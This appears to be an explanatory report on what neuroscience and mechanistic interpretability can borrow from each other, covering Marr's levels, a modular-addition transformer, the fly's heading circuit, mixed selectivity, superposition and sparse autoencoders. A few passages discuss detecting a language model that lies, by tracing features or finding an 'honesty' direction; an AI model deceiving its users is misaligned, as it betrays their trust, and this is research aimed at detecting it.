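# What research on human minds and research on AI internals can use from each other

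## What the two fields study and what would count as help

Interpretability research explains a system's behaviour by what happens inside it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the system is usually a trained neural network. Engineers choose the network's general structure and training data, but nobody writes the rules by which it turns a question into an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for those rules in the network's internal parts and the way they interact. Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists have spent more than a century on a similar problem, how brains produce thought. This report calls their work human-side interpretability.

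*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025, describes neuroscience and AI as "only loosely interconnected". Its programme for joining them is mostly about building better machines, using ideas from brains to make robots sturdier, learning more flexible and energy use lower. Whether people who explain brains and people who explain AI networks can help each other is a separate question, because a method could show how a model reached its answer and still be useless for building anything.

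### One artificial neuron and one real one

An artificial neuron, or unit, is a small piece of arithmetic. Eyewire, a project that enlists the public in mapping real neurons, describes the standard version, in which the unit multiplies each incoming number by the strength of its connection (the weight) and adds up the results. With inputs of 2, 0 and 1 and weights of 0.5, −1 and 1.5, the sum is (2 × 0.5) + (0 × −1) + (1 × 1.5) = 2.5. Under one common rule, the unit passes on a positive sum and otherwise outputs zero, so its output, or activation, is 2.5. If the second input were 4, the sum would be −1.5 and the activation zero, so a negative weight works as inhibition.

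Training sets the weights, so nobody decides what any one unit ends up responding to. Suppose the right answer for those first inputs was 3. The unit's output was 0.5 too low, and the training procedure changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that came through it. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to 0.6, −1 and 1.55, and the same inputs now give 2.75. The second weight doesn't change because its input was zero. A large language model has many layers of units, so the procedure has to work backwards through them to find how much each weight contributed to the error. It then makes the same kind of correction, repeated over billions of weights and an enormous amount of text.

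A biological neuron receives signals across synapses, the junctions where one cell's output reaches the next. If enough excitation arrives in a short time, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels on to downstream neurons. Spikes look much alike, so neuroscientists often just count them. An activation loosely corresponds to the number of spikes per second, called the firing rate.

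There is some dispute about how loose the resemblance is. David Beniaguev and his team at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem worked out how powerful an artificial network must be to replicate the behaviour of a single neuron, and Nautilus concluded that many neurons in the brain are more like deep networks of five to eight layers each. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". If that is right, methods that need only many interacting parts with measurable activity may well carry over from brains to networks, but methods that depend on the units being neurons probably won't.

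Methods for recording brain activity trade coverage against detail. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which follows changes in blood oxygen, and electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, both cover the whole human brain without opening the skull, but neither can pick out single neurons or single spikes. That requires invasive methods, which researchers use mostly in animals. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that implanted electrodes can currently record several thousand neurons at once. Calcium imaging, in which active cells glow under a microscope, can record about a million cortical neurons in a mouse and nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, but it blurs individual spikes together. No method has yet captured more than 90 percent of the neurons in any organism at the resolution of single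 spikes.

Research on anatomy has advanced faster. A connectome maps the neurons in a nervous system and their connections, and several complete ones now exist for the adult fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. But the mapping destroys the tissue, most connectomes lack the molecular detail needed to tell how strongly one cell drives another, and datasets with both wiring and activity from the same animal are very rare.

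The other half of human-side interpretability is cognitive science, which works mainly from behaviour, such as response times, characteristic errors, and what people remember and report. A persistent difficulty is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Two people who both answer 408 when asked for 17 × 24 may have calculated it as 340 + 68 or as 425 − 17, and the answer alone doesn't show which method each used. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts how this difficulty helped to motivate brain imaging, and notes that AI researchers have similarly moved from studying inputs and outputs towards studying what happens in between.

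Shared terms can also mislead. The word "interpretability" means different things in the two fields, as Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) pointed out in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial intelligence versus neuroscience*. An AI researcher usually wants to know how a model's parts produce its output, while a neuroscientist who uses the same network as a model of vision may care more about which brain area each layer corresponds to.

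### Access to a network and access to a brain

In the short essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped start mechanistic interpretability, describes advantages that interpretability researchers have over neuroscientists, though he says he doesn't know much neuroscience. Interpretability researchers can record every unit's response to as many stimuli as they like, without noise or tissue fatigue, and the units are unchanged the next day. They also have the network's weights as well as its wiring. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains that a connectome, or map of a brain's wiring, shows which weights are not zero but not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly.

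Cause and effect is also easier to test in an artificial network. Neuroscientists can switch some neurons on or off with light (optogenetics), but a few lines of code can set any unit in a network to any value or rewrite a single connection. Olah adds feature visualization, which has no close biological equivalent. The researcher starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step until it strongly excites a chosen unit. A unit that fires at photographs of dogs might be detecting heads, ears, or just fur. If the resulting image contains a whole head, with eyes and ears in place, then the unit detects whole heads, because everything in the image is there because it raised the unit's activation. Neuroscientists have tried something similar by using an artificial network as a stand-in for the animal's brain, but Olah doubts that this gives the same guarantee, since the image might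 contain things that excite the stand-in but not the real neuron.

The remaining advantages on his list are that there are fewer neurons to study and that researchers can all study the same ones. Image networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so the early visual layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, contain only about 1,000 distinct neurons on a generous count, against some 150 million in the corresponding first visual area of the human brain. A small group can study every neuron in those layers. Everybody who works on InceptionV1 also has the same network, so Olah and his collaborators all know that unit 447 in layer 4c detects cars. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting cell can record from it only for a short time, and nobody else will ever record from it. He mentions as a bonus that studying artificial networks doesn't require harming animals.

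Olah drew up the list with image classifiers in mind, and some of it applies less well to language models. These models also reuse weights, at every position in a text, but a large one can have millions of distinct units, too many to read one by one. Feature visualization is harder with words because they can't be adjusted in small steps as pixel values can. The point about sharing holds only for models whose developers publish the weights. Companies keep the weights of many of their strongest systems private, so outside researchers have less access to the insides of those systems than a physiologist has to the inside of a mouse.

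Even with complete access to a network, most of the work of understanding it remains. Voss and colleagues compare a network's weights to a compiled computer program, where every instruction is visible but it is hard to know what the values stand for. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, points out that in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a network's circuits grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With 300 neurons, there are about 10<sup>90</sup> subsets that a researcher could silence. Real networks may be much easier to understand than the worst case, but even easy experiments don't help much if nobody knows which ones to run.

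### What brains have that networks lack

Brains also have some advantages as objects of study. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that single neurons are easier to interpret because firing rates can't go below zero and energy and space are scarce. A toy case shows how this could work. Suppose one stimulus drives a pair of neurons at rates (1, 0) and another drives them at (0, 1), so that each neuron stands for one stimulus. An unconstrained network could instead settle on a rotated version, with (0.7, 0.7) for the first stimulus and (−0.7, 0.7) for the second, because the next layer can undo the rotation and produce the same output. Both units would then respond to both stimuli, and neither would stand for just one. A brain can't use that solution because a neuron can't fire at a rate of −0.7. It could raise all the rates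 until none was negative, but the extra spikes would use more energy, which favors the arrangement with one neuron per stimulus.

It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on this difference, because many artificial units can't have negative activations either, and many real neurons respond to mixtures of variables anyway. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the example of dopamine neurons that encode both a stimulus's value and its salience, or how much it stands out.

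Neuroscientists who suspect that a circuit serves navigation can also look for it in rats, bats and people, and biologists know a fair amount about how those species diverged and what their ancestors had to do to survive. Ba proposes to use this by studying animals and machines on puzzles, games and play, arguing that such tasks are objective and evolutionarily conserved, and so narrow down the algorithms that either kind of system might use. Psychologists have run controlled experiments on memory and perception since the nineteenth century, and any new theory of how people remember a list has to fit a very large body of results. No language model has a comparable record, and researchers often haven't characterised a model's behaviour by the time its successor is released. But while biologists can't directly examine a rat's ancestors, anyone with access to copies of a model saved during training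 can examine its internals at each of those stages.

### The question, and a test for answers

In 2019 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, listed questions that mattered for the safety of advanced AI and probably needed expertise from outside the field. One was which techniques for studying animal brains and behaviour will help most in analysing AI systems, especially in making them interpretable. Olah was still asking neuroscientists a version of this question in 2026, in a keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference. According to one attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays? (part 1)* (2026), he argued that brains and language models both have neurons and that the models are easier to study, so anyone who can't understand the models probably can't understand the brain either. The attendee more or less accepted both points but thought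 the talk was poorly received, because scientists who wanted to understand intelligent systems had mostly left for AI and those in the audience wanted to understand animals. Olah's second point also suggests that the help could go the other way, since neuroscientists might find networks useful for testing their tools.

The debate uses "amplification" in two senses. Iterated amplification is a way to train AI in which a person with many AI assistants answers harder questions by splitting them into parts. Human intelligence amplification means raising people's own cognitive ability.

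Likenesses between the two fields are easy to find and don't show that either has helped the other. A method has transferred usefully if it meets three conditions:

1. Its assumptions hold in the new system.
2. It finds something that the receiving field lacked, or would have found only later.
3. The finding survives controls, such as running the same analysis on a system that cannot contain the thing in question.

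The second condition is harder to apply because it depends on what would have happened without the other field. The Transmitter observes that machine-learning researchers who don't borrow from neuroscience often end up reinventing similar tools. In those cases, neuroscience had similar tools first but didn't help the machine-learning researchers.

Tools are the most visible exchange between the two fields. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The first is representational similarity analysis, which compares systems by whether they treat the same pairs of stimuli as alike. Neuroscientists developed it in 2008 for measurements of human brain activity, and others later applied it to artificial networks. The second is the linear probe, a simple model trained to read some property off a network's activations. It is essentially the same as multi-voxel pattern analysis,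 an established way of decoding fMRI. The probe arguably meets the first condition better than its fMRI counterpart does, because an fMRI voxel averages over a great many neurons and an activation is exact. It is less clear that the probe meets the second condition, because the equivalence of the two methods is not evidence that one field borrowed from the other.

The two fields can arrive at the same concept without one having helped the other. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (2021), Olah says he used to think the link between artificial networks and brains was superficial, but changed his mind because he and his colleagues kept finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. His latest example was a set of units in CLIP, a model trained on images and text, that respond to a subject whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or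 a written name. Neuroscientists had reported similar cells in humans, most famously one that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston. This is decent evidence that the two kinds of system have something in common, but weaker evidence of transfer, because the AI researchers found the units by looking inside the model. The concept would meet the second condition if knowing about the human cells had told them where to look or what to try next.

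Warnings can transfer between the fields too. The best example so far began in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis at the time found brain voxels that appeared to respond, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random so that it has learned nothing. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, an uncorrected analysis still found activity that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe still did better than one would expect from a model that had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. It is harder to deal with results that are well above chance but no stronger than those from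 a random network. These can occur because different words still produce different activations when the weights are random, and a probe can pick up on the words.

The remedy is to run every analysis on both the trained network and a copy with random weights, and to count only the difference as a finding. For probes, this removes some false discoveries and shrinks many of the remaining effects. Neuroscientists can't run this control, because they can't randomize a person's synapses and scan again. The warning about testing too many things at once meets the first condition more easily than most tools do, because the danger doesn't depend on what the system is made of.

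## Choosing the level at which to explain a system

We can explain how someone arrived at 408 by saying that they multiplied 17 by 24, by listing the steps they took, which can differ from person to person, or by describing what their neurons did during those steps. Researchers in both fields have to choose among these kinds of explanation before they pick a method, and they usually describe the choice in terms from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. His book *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982, sets out three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents information and the steps that turn input into output. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

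He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate the levels with a cash register, which adds up prices. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) repeats one of Marr's reasons why addition is the right operation, which is that a shopper's total shouldn't depend on the order of the items. The register might store prices as decimal digits and carry the tens, or it might work in binary, and either method could use gears or silicon. Knowing that the register adds isn't enough to work out whether it uses binary, and a complete list of its gears might not reveal that it adds.

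### A network that adds on a circle

One of the best-understood artificial examples is a network that does modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, 100 + 20 is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on this task. It had one layer, with 512 units in its main block. It was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of the unseen pairs right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

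Little is left to discover at the computational level, since the researchers chose the task. The algorithm is less obvious. The network represents each number a as an angle on a circle, 2πka/113 at frequency k, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. It then combines the two inputs using trigonometric identities, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. Wrapping around at 113 needs no extra step, because a full turn returns to the same angle. The network scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is 1 when c is correct.

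One circle isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by eight still scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to 112/113, almost a full turn. The network solves this by using five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by eight scores only about 1.4.

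The implementation level describes where in the weights all this happens. The input weights hold the sines and cosines, the middle of the network multiplies them, and the output weights read the result from ten directions in the space of activations, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Of the 512 units, 433 closely follow a formula with a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of those units with the formula's values, the network's error (its loss) rose by only 3 percent. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output clearly increased the error, while deleting everything else reduced it by 70 percent. These results would be unlikely if the trigonometry were only a convenient description.

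### A ring of neurons that tracks heading

A fruit fly has to do a similar sum. Headings also wrap around, so a fly that faces 300 degrees and turns another 100 ends up at 40. Many animals find their way back after a roundabout trip by combining a running estimate of their heading with the distance they have travelled.

*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes the main recordings. Researchers tether a walking fly in a virtual scene and image its compass neurons, whose branches fill a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body. The neurons' activity forms a single patch, or bump, which moves around the ring as the fly turns. The bump keeps tracking the fly's heading in darkness, so it can't just be a response to landmarks. Other neurons, called P-ENs, push the bump clockwise or counter-clockwise, according to *Neuronal Constituents and Putative Interactions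 Within the Drosophila Ellipsoid Body Neuropil*.

Theorists already had a model for this, the ring attractor. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* describes it as a ring of connected nodes that stores an angle as the position of a bump of activity. Nearby neurons excite each other and inhibition suppresses the rest, so one bump can persist without outside input. Stimulation experiments support the model. In 2017, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate compass neurons at a different point on the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one died out, as expected if the ring can hold only one. The wiring is also consistent with the model. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* reports that the relevant cell types connect in the same pattern all the way around the ellipsoid body, and that some specialized neurons may close what would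 otherwise be a gap in the ring.

So the fly and the transformer are loosely similar at the algorithmic level, because both store a quantity as an angle and add to it by rotating. Their implementations are very different: the fly's ring is an anatomical structure visible under a microscope, while the transformer's circles exist only as patterns across many activations. Someone who searched the transformer for a fly-like ring of units might wrongly conclude that it used some other method.

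### Why these cases were tractable

The fly's compass and the transformer both track something simple, and the fly's anatomy helps researchers a great deal. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* points out that neighbouring compass neurons in insects stand for neighbouring headings and lie along a ring or an arc, while similar cells in mammals are scattered across several brain regions. The transformer is so small that researchers can check its answer on every possible input.

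Probably the biggest advantage is that the ideas needed to recognise each algorithm already existed. He and colleagues note that this is rare in machine learning, where people usually train a network because nobody has an algorithm for the task, and so nobody knows what to look for inside it. Even operations similar to modular addition can need different mathematics. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies other operations of this kind, calls the Fourier method (breaking a pattern into waves of different frequencies) elegant but specific to modular addition. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models would need automated methods.

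### Matching tools to levels

He et al. propose that interpretability researchers adopt Marr's levels, state which level each study addresses, and borrow the tools brain researchers use at that level.

| Level | Tools from research on brains and behaviour | An example in artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Neuroethology (the study of natural behaviour and its neural basis), psychophysics (tightly controlled stimuli), Bayesian models of cognition | Pictures of a cat with an elephant's skin showed that image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape |
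| Algorithmic | Reverse-engineering a candidate algorithm, decoding and encoding models, the geometry of population activity | Probes recovered the grammatical structure of sentences from activations |
| Implementation | Localising a function, measuring what a part responds to, disabling or altering parts | Interventions found a circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence |

Some researchers argue that most interpretability work sits at the implementation level and that the computational level gets too little attention. They quote the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who remarked that a wing would be baffling to anyone who didn't know that birds fly.

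Ku and colleagues give the best evidence that this complaint matters. Developers initially train language models to predict the next piece of text, so a model should do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where how common it is shouldn't matter. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time if it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. Researchers studying a circuit diagram of the counting might never have thought to compare the two numbers, and they didn't need access to the weights to make the prediction. It is less clear how well such predictions hold for models with a lot of further training on other objectives.

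### Working up from circuits or down from concepts

Mechanistic interpretability usually works from the bottom up. To find out whether a model is lying, for example, a researcher would look for features that track things like the truth, the model's goal and the user's beliefs, and then trace how they combine into a false answer. According to He and colleagues, this approach assumes that features are the basic units, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur across models.

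Representation engineering instead starts from a concept, such as honesty. A researcher might record a model's activations while it answers some questions honestly and others dishonestly, find a direction in activation space that separates the two, and push the activations along that direction to see whether the answers change. He et al. connect this approach with a shift in neuroscience from the "Sherringtonian" view, which explains cognition by specific neurons in circuits, to the "Hopfieldian" view, which explains it by the space of patterns a whole population can form.

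The top-down method is much quicker, and researchers can use it to influence a model whose circuits nobody can yet trace. But it starts with a human concept like lying, and the direction it finds might represent something that happens to accompany lying in the chosen examples, such as fiction or role-play. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki similarly argues that brain researchers should start with the brain's hardware and ask what it could do, because everyday terms like "memory" may not correspond to anything in it. Bottom-up work depends less on such terms, but researchers still need some idea of the behaviour to know which circuits are worth tracing.

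*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single way of dividing up a network is correct, and that the best one depends on whether the aim is to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. That seems right for lie detection. A direction in a model's activations that reliably goes with lying could be useful before anyone understands how the model computes it, but we would probably need to know more of the mechanism to predict whether it will still work in a new situation.

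### Hu and colleagues' principles

After choosing a level, researchers still have to decide how much evidence an explanation needs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, offer five principles for deciding this, and a preliminary one about measurement. The modular-addition network is a good test case for these principles because researchers know so much about it.

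Every finding depends partly on how the researcher measured it. Neural networks trained to multiply modulo a prime are an example. Earlier researchers applied the same Fourier analysis that had worked for addition, found a mess of frequencies, and inferred that the networks used a less interpretable algorithm for multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from the choice of analysis. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can write them as 3<sup>2</sup> and 3<sup>3</sup>, add the exponents, and read off 3<sup>5</sup>, which is 5. With a Fourier transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and the network turns out to do essentially the same thing, converting products into sums.

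Principle 1 is to treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the wider population carries the same information, and one who finds a pattern in the population should check whether a few neurons carry it on their own. Principle 2 is to distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses. The modular-addition network's input weights contain six prominent frequencies, but only five play a significant part later in the network, so a probe might detect the sixth without showing anything about how the network adds.

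Principle 3 is to distinguish knowing that a part matters from knowing what it does. Deleting frequency 14 shows that the network needs it, but we need the formula for the units to see what they do with it. Principle 4 is to work out how the roles fit together. In this network, they form a sequence from angles to products to scores. Hu and colleagues support both points with experiments that silenced parts of the brain in songbirds and mice. Principle 5 is to find out what stays the same when the training run, task or model size changes, and then to reconsider the unit of explanation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that networks learned different circuits for the same sums when the training settings changed, and looks for a more abstract description of what those circuits share.

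Most of these principles restate good practice. Nanda and colleagues had followed much of this practice three years earlier, and critics of brain decoding had long distinguished information that is present in the brain from information that the brain uses. Martina Vilas and three colleagues had also proposed a framework based on cognitive neuroscience in *Position* (2024). Hu and colleagues don't test whether researchers who follow the principles reach better explanations. The principles are also more useful for finding gaps in an explanation than for filling them. For example, a warning about measurement might have made someone doubt the earlier results on multiplication, but it wouldn't have helped them work out which transform to use.

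Still, restating good practice can be worthwhile if people keep ignoring it. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers on vision networks repeated much of neuroscience's history, starting with units that responded to recognisable objects and only later finding that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task. The paper mostly adds the order of the questions and the instruction to return to the first one, which make it easier to say exactly what an impressive result has left open.

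### Whether the levels suit language models

Marr developed his levels for vision, where it is fairly natural to say what the system is for. Pillow (2024) thinks they were valuable there, but argues that they have proved less useful overall than hoped and put too much weight on the computational level. It is harder to say what a language model is for. Its goal might be to predict text, follow instructions or write a particular program, and each choice gives a different computational explanation.

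The boundaries between levels can also move. He and colleagues admit that an image classifier that relies on texture could have the goal of recognising objects, with texture as its method, or the goal of recognising objects by texture. Only the first description gives it the same goal as human vision. Researchers even disagree about what counts as the hardware. He and colleagues put a model's units and circuits at the implementation level, while *three levels for large language model cognition* puts circuits at the algorithmic level and only chips and memory at the implementation level. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that people already understand the chips very well, and that the transformer's software specifies a well-defined series of matrix multiplications. Nobody can yet say how a large model does most of what it does, even though two of the three levels might look finished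 on that reading.

Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, accepts that the levels are a "leaky abstraction", meaning that researchers have to argue for where they draw the lines, but defends them as a practical way to sort explanations. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) defended them more strongly, arguing that each level contributes something the others don't. The practical defence is enough for most purposes. Researchers may disagree about whether the weights of the modular-addition network belong to the algorithm or the implementation, but "it adds modulo 113", "it rotates angles" and "these 433 units each follow one frequency" are still different claims that need different evidence.

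The distinctions also help catch mistakes about language models. Psycholinguists often use a model's estimate of how unexpected a word is, called its surprisal, to predict how people process a sentence. Some treat this as a computational-level theory, which would be neutral about how the processing works. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) objects that researchers who pick whichever model best fits the human data have already picked a particular algorithm, and often don't know what it is. A model that fits well can therefore be useful for prediction without showing what people compute when they read, or why.

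## Finding the units: neurons, populations and sparse features

Hu and colleagues advise treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. For decades before that, both fields started from the guess that the unit was the single neuron. This guess worked well at first for vision. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Many of these cells responded little to spots of light but fired rapidly in response to a bar or an edge at the right angle. A cell that responded to vertical edges barely responded to horizontal ones. To explain this, Hubel and Wiesel later proposed a circuit in which a cell detects an edge by adding up signals from cells that respond to spots lying in a row.

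Units in artificial vision networks turned out to be similar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers visualised what AlexNet, an early image classifier, had learned, and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones. InceptionV1, another image classifier, has a family of curve detectors, each for curves at a different angle, and its deeper layers have units for whole objects, such as cars. Other researchers found units in language networks that track quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Not every unit is like these, however, so interpretability has required more than labelling units one by one.

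### Cells and units that respond to several things

Many units weren't like these. The most famous exception, also in InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AI researchers call such units polysemantic, and they make it hard to say what a circuit containing them does. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes them as a significant barrier to the original project of reverse-engineering that network.

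Neuroscientists had found something similar in the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is important for planning and holding things in mind. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order in two kinds of memory test. Many cells responded to mixtures of the object, its place in the sequence and the kind of test, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. They argued that this mixing helps the brain.

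For example, suppose a monkey should press a lever only for object B in test 1 and object A in test 2. Let t be 0 in test 1 and 1 in test 2, and let o be 0 for object A and 1 for object B, so the monkey should press when exactly one of t and o is 1. Suppose one cell's firing rate equals t, another's equals o, and a downstream cell can only take a weighted sum of the two. If the sum is 1 when either cell fires alone, it is 2 when both fire, so the downstream cell can't respond to each one alone without also responding to both together. Adding a third cell that fires only when t and o are both 1 solves the problem, because the downstream cell can then compute t + o − 2(t × o), which is 1 when the monkey should press and 0 otherwise. A third cell that added t and o wouldn't help, since the downstream cell can already do that sum. The useful kind of mixing is therefore nonlinear. Rigotti and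 his colleagues found many cells with nonlinear mixing, and the variety it gave to the population's activity fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

The practical lesson for neuroscientists was to study populations. A decoder reading many mixed cells can recover which object the monkey saw even if no single cell stands for that object. But a decoder finds only the variables that somebody has thought to label. This is a minor problem in an experiment with a few variables, all chosen by the experimenter, but it is serious in a language model because nobody has a list of what the network represents.

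### Superposition

AI researchers proposed a different reason for the mixing, that a network may need to represent more things than it has units. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that a network with 1,000 neurons and one concept per neuron could represent at most 1,000 concepts. In practice it would run out of neurons much sooner, because recognising dogs well takes many smaller concepts, such as a dog's face.

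The proposed solution combines two hypotheses, which Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread states separately. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that these directions are sometimes easy to find because they line up with single neurons, as many do in InceptionV1's early layers. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can store more features than it has units by letting the directions overlap.

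The smallest useful example has three features and two units. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for a feature is found by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's arrow and adding the results. If only the first feature is active, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which recovers the features exactly.

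If the first two features are both active, their arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Setting the negative reading to zero leaves the right two features, but at half their proper strength. If all three are active, the arrows cancel and the activations are zero, so all three readings are zero too.

How well this works depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, exactly one is active in about 2.9 percent of cases and two or more in about 0.03 percent. The network can therefore represent a third feature while making an error only about once in every hundred times that any feature is active. If each were active half the time, errors would be more common than exact readings.

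This arrangement is confusing when the units are examined one at a time. The first unit has an activation of 1 for one feature and −0.5 for each of the other two, so it reacts to all three. Packing in more features also makes them harder to read. Astral Codex Ten describes a network with five concepts in two neurons, where activating "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". If five arrows are evenly spaced, a single active feature gives each of its neighbours a reading of 0.31, so the network needs a threshold to remove small positive readings as well as a rule to remove negative ones. Large networks have room for many more features, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of units.

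A unit can also be polysemantic without any superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses this because researchers often treat the two as the same thing. In the rotated code from Whittington and Dorrell's argument about firing rates, both units respond to both stimuli, but with two units for two stimuli, nothing has to overlap. The mixed cells in Rigotti's monkeys are another example, since the experiment had only a few variables and the cortex has a great many cells. Finding a mixed unit therefore isn't enough to show that a network represents more features than it has units.

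### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without labels. The method they settled on started as a theory of the visual cortex. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field set out to explain why cells like Hubel and Wiesel's respond to edges. They assumed that the brain describes each image as a sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. If x is a patch of an image, d<sub>1</sub>, d<sub>2</sub> and so on are the patterns, and a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> and so on are their strengths, the aim is to make this cost as small as possible:

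‖x − (a<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + …)‖² + λ(|a<sub>1</sub>| + |a<sub>2</sub>| + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the strengths, weighted by λ. (Olshausen and Field considered several penalties, of which this is the simplest.) The three arrows show why the penalty matters. The activations (1, 0) equal the first arrow at strength 1, but they also equal the three arrows at strengths 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, because equal amounts of all three cancel. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty favors the description with a single feature.

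Training alternates between two steps. With the dictionary fixed, the procedure searches for the strengths that give the lowest total of error and penalty for each patch. It then changes the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, while limiting their size so that large patterns can't make the penalty meaningless. The procedure contained no information about cells or edges, but after training on many patches of natural scenes, most of the patterns were short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the ones that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

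A sparse autoencoder keeps the dictionary and the idea of sparsity, and changes most of the rest:

1. The input x is a list of a network's activations, not a patch of an image.
2. An encoder replaces the search. It computes all the strengths in one step, as z = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>(x − b<sub>pre</sub>) + b<sub>enc</sub>), where W<sub>enc</sub> is a table of learned weights, the b terms are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.
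3. A decoder rebuilds the activations as W<sub>dec</sub>z + b<sub>pre</sub>. Each column of W<sub>dec</sub> is one dictionary pattern, and researchers hope that it is one feature's direction.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to lower the reconstruction error and the penalty.
5. In a common variant called TopK, the encoder keeps only the k largest strengths and there is no penalty.

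The penalty makes every active feature look weaker than it is, and TopK fixes this. For example, if a feature's true strength is 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss for an estimated strength a is (1 − a)² + 0.2a, which is lowest at a = 0.9.

Replacing the search with a one-step encoder makes the method fast enough for very many activations, but less accurate. Suppose the first two of the three arrows are each active at strength 1, and strengths can't be negative, as in a sparse autoencoder. A search can find the sparsest exact description, which is 1, 1 and 0. No one-step encoder can get this right for every pair. To report the first feature at full strength whether it occurs alone, with the second or with the third, the encoder's weights for that feature would have to give zero for the second and third arrows. But the three arrows add up to zero, so those weights would also give zero for the first.

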